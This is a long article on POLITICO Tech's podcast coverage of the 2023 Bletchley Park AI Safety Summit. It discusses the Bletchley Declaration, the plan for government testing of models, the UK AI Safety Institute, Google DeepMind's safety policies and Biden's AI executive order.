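# POLITICO Tech's podcast coverage of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

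## The podcast, the summit and the episodes

POLITICO Tech was a technology policy podcast from the political news organisation POLITICO. In the autumn of 2023 its host, Steven Overly, interviewed the British technology secretary, a senior British civil servant, Google DeepMind's general counsel and a White House adviser on AI, all within a month of the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. At the time, the British and US governments were each working out in public what to do about the most advanced AI models, and each wanted credit for leading.

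The show was new at the time of the summit. *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast* (Roush, 2023) announced it on 1 August, with Overly as host. Overly had been POLITICO's global trade reporter and had earlier covered the technology industry's lobbying in Washington. Pod Engine's *POLITICO Tech*, a podcast directory page, dates the first episode in the feed to 3 March 2020, so POLITICO probably reused an existing feed for the new show.

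POLITICO billed the podcast as a "daily download on the disruption that technology is bringing to politics and policy". In 2023 it came out on weekdays. Overly released fifteen episodes in the fifteen working days from 16 October to 3 November, none longer than 25 minutes. The guest list suggests a Washington audience. Guests that autumn included Senator Mark Warner, Representatives Ted Lieu and Yvette Clarke, the Commerce Department official behind new limits on chip exports to China, and Microsoft's president, who appeared on the morning of a Senate forum on AI.

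POLITICO released the show on weekdays into March 2025, then on Mondays and Thursdays, and by October of that year only on Thursdays. In *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, Roush (2026) covered the start of a larger technology project that September. The old feed now carries that project's podcast, *Decoded by POLITICO*, which has a new team of hosts and comes out on successive weekdays.

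### Why Britain called a summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, agreed with President Biden in June 2023 that Britain would host an international meeting on AI risk, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Sunak also wanted the UK to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase LBC quoted in *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*. Bletchley Park, in Milton Keynes, was the base of Britain's codebreakers in the Second World War, and ministers liked to call it the birthplace of computer science.

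The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, set out the official case. It argued that models many times more powerful than existing ones might soon appear, and that even the people building such models found their abilities hard to predict. It narrowed the agenda to two dangers. One was misuse, for example a bad actor getting help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions.

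Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. They insisted that they were avoiding duplication, not playing these problems down. Still, the choice put the harms that AI systems already cause outside the main agenda before any delegate arrived.

The agenda focused on "frontier AI". The UK government used this term for highly capable general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, with abilities that equal or surpass those of "today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can generate text themselves. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and warns that later frontier systems might use other technology.

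The definition is relative. It contains no threshold of size, cost or computing power, and the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. This keeps the term from going out of date, but regulators have no number to check. The boundary was also less strict than "general-purpose" implies, because officials included some narrow systems, built for a single task, if their abilities were dangerous enough.

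### Who came

Officials had planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 attended. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the British hosts, 46 academic and civil society bodies, seven multilateral organisations and 40 companies and industry groups. UKTN reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, which was slightly awkward for Sunak, who hoped to make Britain a home for AI safety. China sent a government delegation, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States.

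### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI and how they meant to work together. The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. A week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Paul Scully, then minister for tech, gave Parliament the figure of 28 governments, which matches the list without the EU. Chile is on the Declaration but not among the summit's confirmed attendees, while New Zealand was a confirmed attendee but joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024.

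The signatories began the Declaration with AI in general, noting that it was already used in housing, employment, health and justice and posed significant risks there. They called for work on fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight, and acknowledged the danger of deceptive content. The Declaration therefore covers present harms, which the governments called "critically important".

The passage on frontier AI uses stronger language. The governments saw substantial risks from intentional misuse and from unintended problems of control, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation that frontier systems might amplify. They also accepted that the most significant capabilities had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". That sentence, which both China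 and the United States endorsed, is probably the most notable in the document.

What the governments took on is much more modest. Their agenda had two parts:

- to identify the safety risks they all cared about and build a shared scientific understanding of them, keeping it current as capabilities grew;
- to develop their own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and expertise inside government.

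The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to continue their discussions. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged these developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding. Its verbs are "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", and the only future action it dates is another meeting, which the signatories hope to hold in 2024. In the UK government's text, the signatories also recognise that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That provision allowed Britain and the United States to agree on the dangers without agreeing on how to address them domestically.

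### Testing, a scientific report and more summits

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies went further and settled on a plan for testing new models, which the chair recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company was in the group.

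Under the plan, governments would ensure that outside evaluators tested frontier models before and after release. The evaluators would look for capabilities that threatened national security or public safety, or that could seriously harm society. Governments would share results where they safely could and work towards common methods. The UK offered as its contribution its new AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body for testing models and researching their risks. It wanted its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

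Each government's role covered models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, so most of the testing would fall to the US government, regardless of what the UK built.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The joint statement is less firm, with governments saying that they "recognise their increasing role" and "plan" to invest. It sets no terms for access to models and no deadline for developers to hand them over, and it gives no government the power to stop a release after a bad result.

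The summit also led to a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, to chair the group writing this "State of the Science" report. A panel with members from the participating countries would advise the group. All the countries present, including those outside the testing plan, welcomed the project, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

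Two more summits were already planned, a small virtual one co-hosted by South Korea within six months and the next in-person one in France a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but the French one slipped to February 2025. In the notes to an interview with Bengio just before the French summit, POLITICO described an international agenda that had moved from reducing AI's risks to "rolling it out fast".

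The UK government's summary also lists eight subjects that participants wanted to discuss again, including some ideas much bolder than anything they agreed on. Several people thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Someone proposed that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Others wanted governments to begin testing a model early in its training rather than waiting until it was finished. Participants disagreed about open-source models, which might be riskier but might also help safety research.

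Participants also raised present harms on both days, including election interference, crime, discrimination and inequality, and pressed for governments to treat them as urgently as the risks of frontier AI. The British summary records no agreement on which risks should come first, only that work on one kind did not rule out work on the other.

### The seven episodes

POLITICO Tech covered the summit and the British–American dealings around it in seven episodes. The episode lengths below are rounded to the nearest minute.

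| Date | Title or subject | Guest | Guest's post | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | How the U.K. wants to steer the AI debate | Michelle Donelan | UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology | 25 min |
| 19 October 2023 | What's behind the U.K.'s AI blitz | Emran Mian | Senior UK civil servant for technology | 18 min |
| 24 October 2023 | Google DeepMind talks AI risks | Tom Lue | General counsel, Google DeepMind | 23 min |
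| 31 October 2023 | The TL;DR on Biden's AI EO | Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | 12 min |
| 2 November 2023 | In the battle for AI leadership: U.S. vs. U.K.? | Eugene Daniels | POLITICO journalist, co-author of its Playbook newsletter | 16 min |
| 15 November 2023 | Inside Michelle Donelan's British tech invasion | Michelle Donelan | As above | 18 min |
| 2 April 2024 | Subject: the US–UK memorandum on AI safety | Michelle Donelan | As above | 19 min |

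The coverage was heavier before the summit than during it. On 1 November, as delegates arrived at Bletchley Park, the episode was about internet blackouts in Gaza. The next day's episode, POLITICO's *In the battle for AI leadership* (2023), did cover the summit, but as a conversation between two POLITICO journalists about political jockeying between the two countries. On 3 November Overly moved on to election betting. None of the notes POLITICO published in those days describes an interview recorded at Bletchley Park. The one summit interview with a stated venue, POLITICO's *What's behind the U.K.'s AI blitz* (2023), took place before an audience at the British ambassador's residence in Washington. Although the podcast had British guests, it covered the summit for a Washington audience and largely from that city.

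The seven summit episodes were a small part of the show's AI coverage that autumn. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's chancellor, appeared in September to promote the UK as a technology hub. In the second half of October, POLITICO also interviewed a co-author of the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the president of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, who spoke about how AI could worsen existing barriers to justice. Daily listeners would have heard rather more about AI's present harms than the summit episodes suggest.

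No freely readable transcript of any of the seven episodes has turned up, only the short notes that POLITICO published with each one. The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts of two, POLITICO's *Google DeepMind talks AI risks* (2023) and the 2 November conversation. Pod Engine has transcripts for 370 of the feed's 1,053 episodes, available in full only to paying customers. Its public page does not identify all 370, so they may include some of the seven. For the Mian and Buchanan interviews and all three with Donelan, the notes are the only text found.

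Notes of this kind are good evidence of who spoke, when and on what subject, but poor evidence of what the guest argued. According to the notes for the Lue interview, for instance, Lue will explain how Google DeepMind is answering the questions of how regulators should assess AI's risks and who should bear responsibility for them, but the notes do not include his answers. Remarks that a guest made elsewhere in the same weeks can show what that person thought at the time, but not whether they said it to Overly.

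## Before the summit: two British officials and a Google DeepMind lawyer

### Donelan and the rumours about new bodies

Michelle Donelan appeared on POLITICO Tech on 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the summit opened, to discuss the summit and where the UK wanted to position itself in the global conversation about AI. The notes to the episode, *How the U.K. wants to steer the AI debate* (2023), describe the summit as the cornerstone of Britain's attempt to be at the forefront of that conversation and say British officials were "very eager to talk about" it.

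Only one outside account of Donelan's answers has turned up. *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from the British data policy group Connected by Data, reported that she played down rumours of a new global regulator but did not deny that the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team studying advanced models, could develop into an AI safety institute. The account is part of one sentence in a long round-up and does not quote her, so it is hard to know how firmly she put either point.

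Journalists had by then spent two weeks guessing what the summit would create, and they had three quite different bodies in mind. A global regulator would have rules to enforce on companies. An international research body would advise governments on the science. A British safety institute would test models for one government, whatever other countries did. Connected by Data traced how the guesses changed:

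| Date in October 2023 | Who | What they reported or said |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | POLITICO | Britain might create an AI safety institute, perhaps out of the Taskforce |
| 10 | The Guardian | The focus was not on a single new institution |
| 17 | Donelan, on POLITICO Tech | Played down a global regulator, did not deny an institute |
| 19 | Financial Times | A global advisory group might emerge, separate from a planned UK institute |
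| 26 | POLITICO | Leaked drafts of the summit statement were a "blow" to a global research body |
| 26, later that morning | Rishi Sunak | Announced a UK institute and proposed a global expert panel |

Donelan was right on both points, but neither was hard to predict. POLITICO had reported on the institute two weeks before she spoke, and the Financial Times was treating it as a plan two days after. She probably declined to deny the story because the prime minister was about to announce the institute, as ministers often do.

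A global regulator was never likely, because the UK government was in no hurry to regulate AI at home and so had little reason to propose regulating it worldwide. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society on 26 October that he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. Asked about regulation, he said the UK "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate" and that it was hard to regulate something you did not fully understand, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Chatham House wrote the same day, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), that neither the summit nor the institute should be expected to produce a new international regulatory framework, though both could be important first steps.

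The research body did better, although it was scaled back. Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate the summit statement. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which drew on the Guardian's reporting, reported that they were also promoting the British taskforce for a global role. On 26 October, however, Sunak proposed a panel of experts to write a report on the science, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. This became Bengio's "State of the Science" report.

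The Taskforce did become the institute, as the government confirmed on the summit's second day in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Donelan (2023) informed a House of Lords committee the same day in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety research and evaluations moved to the institute. Donelan's department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

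Britain's institute would evaluate models for misuse, effects on society, security weaknesses and loss of control. It would not regulate companies or make government policy, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explains. It has been called the AI Security Institute since early 2025, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed AI safety body in the world.

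### Why frontier risks came first

In a speech on 30 October at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit, Donelan argued that Britain was among the top three nations in AI, alongside the United States and China (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*). As evidence, she cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to open their first non-US offices in Britain. She credited a "pro-innovation, pro-business, pro-safety" approach.

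She was less clear about why the summit should put frontier AI first. She said that some risks were already causing harm, that nobody knew whether, how or when others would appear, and that the greatest risk was doing nothing. This is a reason to act on AI risk in general, but it does not explain why a two-day meeting should concentrate on the uncertain risks.

Her colleagues gave better reasons. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, repeated the official argument about duplication, telling UKTN in *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* that Britain did not want to add to "an already crowded space". Hogarth said in the government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that the summit focused on frontier models because they were the most capable, and more capable systems could bring more risk.

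Camrose's argument depends on other international bodies doing their job, and Hogarth's on capability being a good guide to danger. That is plausible for cyberattacks or weapons but much less so for a biased hiring tool. The choice was already well advanced by the time of these interviews. Bloomberg, which had seen a draft of the Bletchley Declaration, reported in Fortune (2023) on 19 October that the draft contained the warning of catastrophic harm and the concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

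### Mian at the ambassador's residence

Emran Mian's interview, released on 19 October, was part of the effort to promote the summit. POLITICO described the evening, with guests from Washington's technology world, as part of a "promotional blitz". The embassy also used other podcasts. In Washington AI Network's *The UK's first-ever 'AI Safety Summit' preview with Paul Rennie OBE* (2023), Rennie, who led the embassy's global economy team, said the aim was a common understanding of a "floor" and not "some kind of ceiling". He presumably meant to reassure Americans who feared that Britain wanted to limit what their companies could build.

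Nobody seems to have reported what Mian told the guests. The closest available record is the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a full transcript of his long session with MPs on 8 November, six days after the summit ended. Mian, then director general for digital technologies and telecoms in Donelan's department, appeared with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Mian was by then defending a finished event under hostile questioning, so he may well have put things differently in Washington.

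Asked why Britain needed a safety institute, Mian gave MPs three reasons. Companies had a commercial incentive to rush to market. They would also be "marking their own homework", a phrase he borrowed from Sunak. The science of evaluating models was also so new that the case for public funding was unusually strong.

Clifford gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in the summer of 2022 and then tested for six months, mostly in-house. He thought this was responsible, but said OpenAI could wait because it had no significant rival selling a similar chatbot. With the next model, every month of testing would be a month without customers. He added that private companies could not test properly for the worst cyber and biological threats because they lacked the state's knowledge of them.

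He also explained how the testing should work. Governments should get a model in whatever form the public would get it:

- if a company offers the model only through a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot;
- if customers can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, testers need to try that as well;
- if the company releases the whole model openly, testers need the whole model.

The government was therefore not asking companies to hand over private model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It wanted "logging-free access", so that developers could not use the testers' questions in later versions. Three leading labs had promised access over the summer, but officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements in November.

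That principle is workable for misuse, since criminals would generally have the same access as other customers. It fits loss of control less well, because a model could cause trouble inside the company that built it before the public had used it, and testing the public version would come too late.

On the summit's scope, Mian told MPs that the split between campaigners worried about present-day risks and companies worried about existential ones was "massively oversold". He said models were developing so fast that some "long-term" risks might not be long-term. The new institute, he said, would test general-purpose models before release, while existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection, would deal with harms from particular uses.

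Mian had trouble maintaining that position. Early in the session he described harms from the deployment of AI as "non-safety issues" and left them to the regulators. When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether bias in tenant screening was a safety issue, Mian answered that safety included "issues that are presenting now". That would make the institute's remit much wider than the division of labour suggested. He also could not yet tell MPs whether the institute would give regulators technical guidance.

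Clifford, rather than Mian, answered the committee's questions about China. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked why China had not joined the plan for testing models. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He said the organisers had always intended to hold a session for "like-minded" countries on the second day, and Chinese ministers attended a parallel one on the scientific report. He added that Chinese AI companies served customers only in China, where Western companies had none, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". Bell pointed out that this could change.

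Clifford's account is consistent with Camrose's statement before the summit that leaving out the second-largest AI power risked a "bipolar world" in handling frontier risk. Besides the commercial explanation, Clifford told MPs that the testing was intrusive and that Britain had no broad security cooperation with China. Those reasons would have kept China out of the testing regardless of where its companies sold their products.

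### Lue and Google DeepMind's safety policies

Tom Lue was Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance when POLITICO released his interview on 24 October. According to Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, he had earlier led the White House budget office's legal team, and he later became Google DeepMind's vice president for frontier AI global affairs. No free text of Lue's answers to POLITICO about risk and responsibility is available, but the company published its own answers three days later.

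Donelan had written to leading AI companies in September to ask for their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published replies on 27 October. The same day, the government issued a paper of suggested practices. The main one was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if they appear, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. Officials said explicitly that companies did not have to follow the paper.

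Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* first describes the company's existing process for reviewing models. A dedicated team looked at each proposed model and, where it saw possible risks, worked with the developers on an ethics and safety assessment, which they updated as the model progressed. Leading models also went through evaluations. An internal council of senior leaders then recommended whether to continue and on what conditions.

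Evaluations of the language models the company had already released covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion. Tests for dangerous capabilities were still in development and would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

The more ambitious part was a scheme that the company said it was exploring for future models:

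1. Before training, staff would put a model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models, leaving a margin for error.
2. During training, they would check that it was not doing significantly better than predicted. Some categories would need safeguards already at this stage.
3. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category. Developers who wanted looser ones would have to go to an expert committee, which would look at test results and other evidence.

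For the riskiest categories, safeguards might include strict information security and tracking every deployment so that the company could withdraw the model. Restrictions stay in place until someone makes the case for relaxing them, which is a sensible default. The weak point is the first step, forecasting a model's capabilities by comparing it with earlier models. Google DeepMind itself warned that a sudden jump in capabilities could be a key source of large-scale risk, and that is when the forecast is least reliable. The company would have to monitor the model during training to catch what the forecast missed.

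The UK government counted any model that matched the best of the day as frontier AI, while Google DeepMind used "frontier" for the next generation of models, which it was still anticipating. The company thought existing models were unlikely to need the new methods. A reader of both documents could therefore easily think the company was describing safeguards for the products people were using in October 2023, but the scheme applied to none of them.

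Google DeepMind held developers responsible for anticipating risks but wanted safety policies at several layers. It argued that some problems were better handled in the product built on a model than in the model itself. It supported government efforts to start an industry of independent checks, and was working with the Taskforce on access for selected researchers. It also wanted governments to avoid stifling innovation unnecessarily.

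The British organisers focused more on the model. Clifford told MPs that safety "has to happen at the model layer", because a small business using someone else's system could not pay for the necessary testing. Mian raised a related concern that liability "can end up in the wrong place" if a small company does not know what data went into a model or what biases it has. A contract with the model's supplier would normally settle that, he said, but the difference in size might make it hard for the smaller company to get the information it needed.

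The public seems to have preferred a third party. The British government released a nine-country survey with the companies' policies. In seven of the countries, people most often chose an AI safety institute to have overall responsibility for safe AI.

Lue's own opinions are easier to find in *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue* (Robertson, 2023), a December interview for POLITICO's Digital Future Daily newsletter, about six weeks after the podcast. Lue said that polarised talk of existential risk could overshadow more immediate risks, and that developers and governments had to consider the whole range. He wanted more AI expertise in government and welcomed the new British and American institutes. He also promoted Gemini, the model Google had launched that week, as having the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date. This compares Gemini only with Google's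 own models, so it is little evidence that the evaluations were good enough.

In its 2023 reply, Google DeepMind wrote that future models would require a framework linking capabilities to safeguards. It now has one, the Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version and called it the company's most comprehensive approach yet to severe risks. Lue and a colleague discussed the framework on a CNBC podcast. The podcast's notes list some of the risks the framework addresses: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and "socio-affective concerns" about people's emotional and social relationships with AI. Lue also argued on the podcast for harmonised standards across the EU, the US and Asia.

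### Did the companies set the agenda?

Some critics thought businesses like Lue's had too much say at Bletchley. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, was invited to the summit but warned beforehand that it risked achieving very little, with powerful technology companies capturing the agenda. Connected by Data reported the remark and noted that the Telegraph had similar worries.

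Clifford replied for the organisers at the November hearing. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, feared that only big developers could afford to meet safety requirements. Clifford agreed that this was "a huge risk" but rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He said that under the British approach, anyone building something unusually powerful should face extra scrutiny. Very large corporations were handing over models for testing, he said, and small firms could carry on without a new burden.

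This answers Fletcher well but does little to answer Leahy, who complained that the summit would demand too little of the big companies. Clifford's other evidence supports the critics on this point. He told MPs that the testing agreement was not law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He was also about to return to his own investment business, which helps entrepreneurs build technology companies, mostly in AI.

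None of this proves that the companies wrote the agenda. It would be odd for an industry to want government testers to have access to its unreleased models, unless it expected the alternative to be stricter. Google DeepMind (2024) did praise the summit six months later for delivering "concrete international action" on potential future risks. Clifford conceded to MPs that there were reasonable criticisms of the government's relationship with big companies. He also said that delegates at Bletchley had often asked whether so few companies should control such powerful models, and he counted that among the big questions the summit had left unanswered.

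## During the summit week: the White House order and the rivalry with London

### Buchanan and the executive order

President Biden signed the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, appeared on POLITICO Tech on 31 October. He had taught at Georgetown University, where he worked on cybersecurity and AI. He joined the White House in 2021 and became special adviser in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive interview White House special advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024).

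The notes for POLITICO's episode *The TL;DR on Biden's AI EO* (2023) introduce the guest as one of the order's architects and describe the order as a message to Washington, Silicon Valley and the world that the United States would both create AI and regulate it. The episode is the shortest of the seven, and the order fills 36 pages. Without a transcript, the text of the order is the best guide to what he came to explain.

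Most of that text, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), consists of instructions to government departments. The part that mattered most to developers of the largest models is short. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents make demands on industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose reporting duties. Companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to, would have to tell the government:

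- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities and replicate itself, but under that wording a company that had not tested for a danger had no results to share.

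The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. Its examples of such tasks were making weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

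This would have been hard to apply to a model that did not exist yet, so the order set a threshold to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria. The duties covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

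American regulators therefore had a number to check, which the British definition of frontier AI did not provide. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and the separate figure for biology implied that a fairly small model could be dangerous too. Robertson (2023) reported in *A prism on the AI future* that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, was still hoping that week for a common definition of a frontier model.

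### Reports by law, access by consent

In his Royal Society speech, Sunak had ruled out a rush to regulate and proposed instead to build expertise within government to test models. He had already put £100 million into the Frontier AI Taskforce, and said leading companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models.

American officials could demand information, but the reporting rules did not empower them to test a model themselves or stop its release. British officials had recruited testers but depended on companies for access to the models.

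Some in Britain supported an approach closer to the American one. On 2 November the Labour Party, then in opposition, said companies should have to report to a regulator before training models above a certain capability level, according to the New Statesman.

The order drew criticism from both sides in Washington. In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Nover quoted Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, who called it an "important first step" but regretted that it did not ban harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center thought many modest-sized and open-source companies would face unexpected government scrutiny. That is hard to reconcile with the order's reporting threshold, which only very large training runs would reach, although the Commerce Department could have lowered it later.

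President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed another in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities. Relying on voluntary review brings American policy closer to Britain's 2023 approach, and it has the same weakness, since a major developer can decline to take part. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

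### Daniels and the contest for leadership

Eugene Daniels had been reporting from London on the "political jockeying" between the two countries when he discussed it with Overly on 2 November. The day before, he and Vincent Manancourt had published a POLITICO article that began, "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." The Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group that admired Harris's record on AI, reprinted the full article in a press release, *FLASHBACK* (2024), as she began her run for president.

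Harris spoke to about 250 guests at the US embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, while the summit's delegates were meeting 50 miles away. She announced an American AI Safety Institute, which Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* places within NIST. She also said the administration intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

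The better evidence of rivalry comes from Harris's own staff. In *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, Bilbassy-Charters (2023) passed on to other reporters a White House briefing saying that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Aides told Daniels and Manancourt that she wanted the American approach to be the blueprint for every country, including the UK, and that she disliked arriving on trips "empty handed". One official recalled that in June she pressed colleagues for a timetable to finish the order as fast as possible. Political staff have good reason to exaggerate their boss's part in a success, but these aides made little effort to hide the competition.

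Sunak denied that there was a rivalry. Asked on another POLITICO podcast, Power Play, whether Washington had upstaged him, he said he thought "actually the opposite" and was really pleased about the order and the speech. He told Harris at Downing Street that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant". In his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he presented the two safety institutes as a decision he had taken "along with Vice President Kamala Harris". Harris praised his leadership and said they had discussed how the institutes would collaborate.

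Hosts and guests say such things at most summits. The New Statesman made a better argument for the same view. It pointed out that Washington had already been moving towards more regulation, through talks with the EU and a February announcement on military AI, and that the whole aim of Sunak's conference was to draw more attention to AI. An earlier POLITICO Tech episode fits this account. According to POLITICO, Overly interviewed Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, on 29 September about the order the administration was already drafting and its efforts to get other countries aligned on AI.

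The two readings are compatible. The White House wanted credit and made sure it had something to show in London, but it also signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the testing plan. Sunak probably had more to lose from sharing the attention. Conner told Nover that the prime minister faced "truly dire" polls, with an election due by January 2025, and needed the summit to project success at home. Daniels and Manancourt noted that most leading AI companies were American, so it was unclear how Britain's institute would fare once the United States backed its own. Companies were already complaining in private about how many governments wanted to inspect their models.

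### Existential to whom?

The two governments also differed over which dangers deserved the most attention. In her speech, Harris named AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons as threats that could endanger humanity's existence and "demand global action". She then asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people affected, such as an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, or the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was disinformation, which she called a danger to democracy. White House officials summed up her point with a question she often asked, "existential to whom?"

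Harris used "existential" to describe the effect on the person harmed rather than the number of lives at stake. This does not make a wrongful imprisonment as bad as a pandemic, and she did not claim that it did. Her stronger point was that these harms were already happening, so acting on them could be justified without a forecast. The White House briefing added that earlier technological changes had often left behind groups including workers, women and people in poorer countries.

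Sunak had told the Royal Society that losing control of AI was among the "most unlikely but extreme" cases, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But he said the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act, particularly when many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning. Like Clifford, he thought only governments could properly assess national security risks, which is a good reason for a state to specialise in them. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* still thought speculative catastrophes were getting too much attention and real harms too little.

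Clifford, like Mian, rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks. He told reporters at Bletchley that companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks frontier risks are decades away, but it does not address the kinds of harm Harris was talking about, which existing systems were already causing.

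British and American policies were closer than the two governments' speeches suggested. Sunak promised that Britain's institute would study bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks. Biden condemned discrimination, fraud and invasions of privacy in his order, but largely left them to government departments and existing law. The order's new reporting duties for developers of the largest models targeted biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, much the same dangers Sunak had put first.

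The Bletchley Declaration mentions both kinds of harm, but governments could easily endorse a text that lists both without deciding how to divide their effort. Robertson called the difference a "philosophical split" and pointed out that governments have limited political capital, so their order of priorities matters even when they ignore neither harm.

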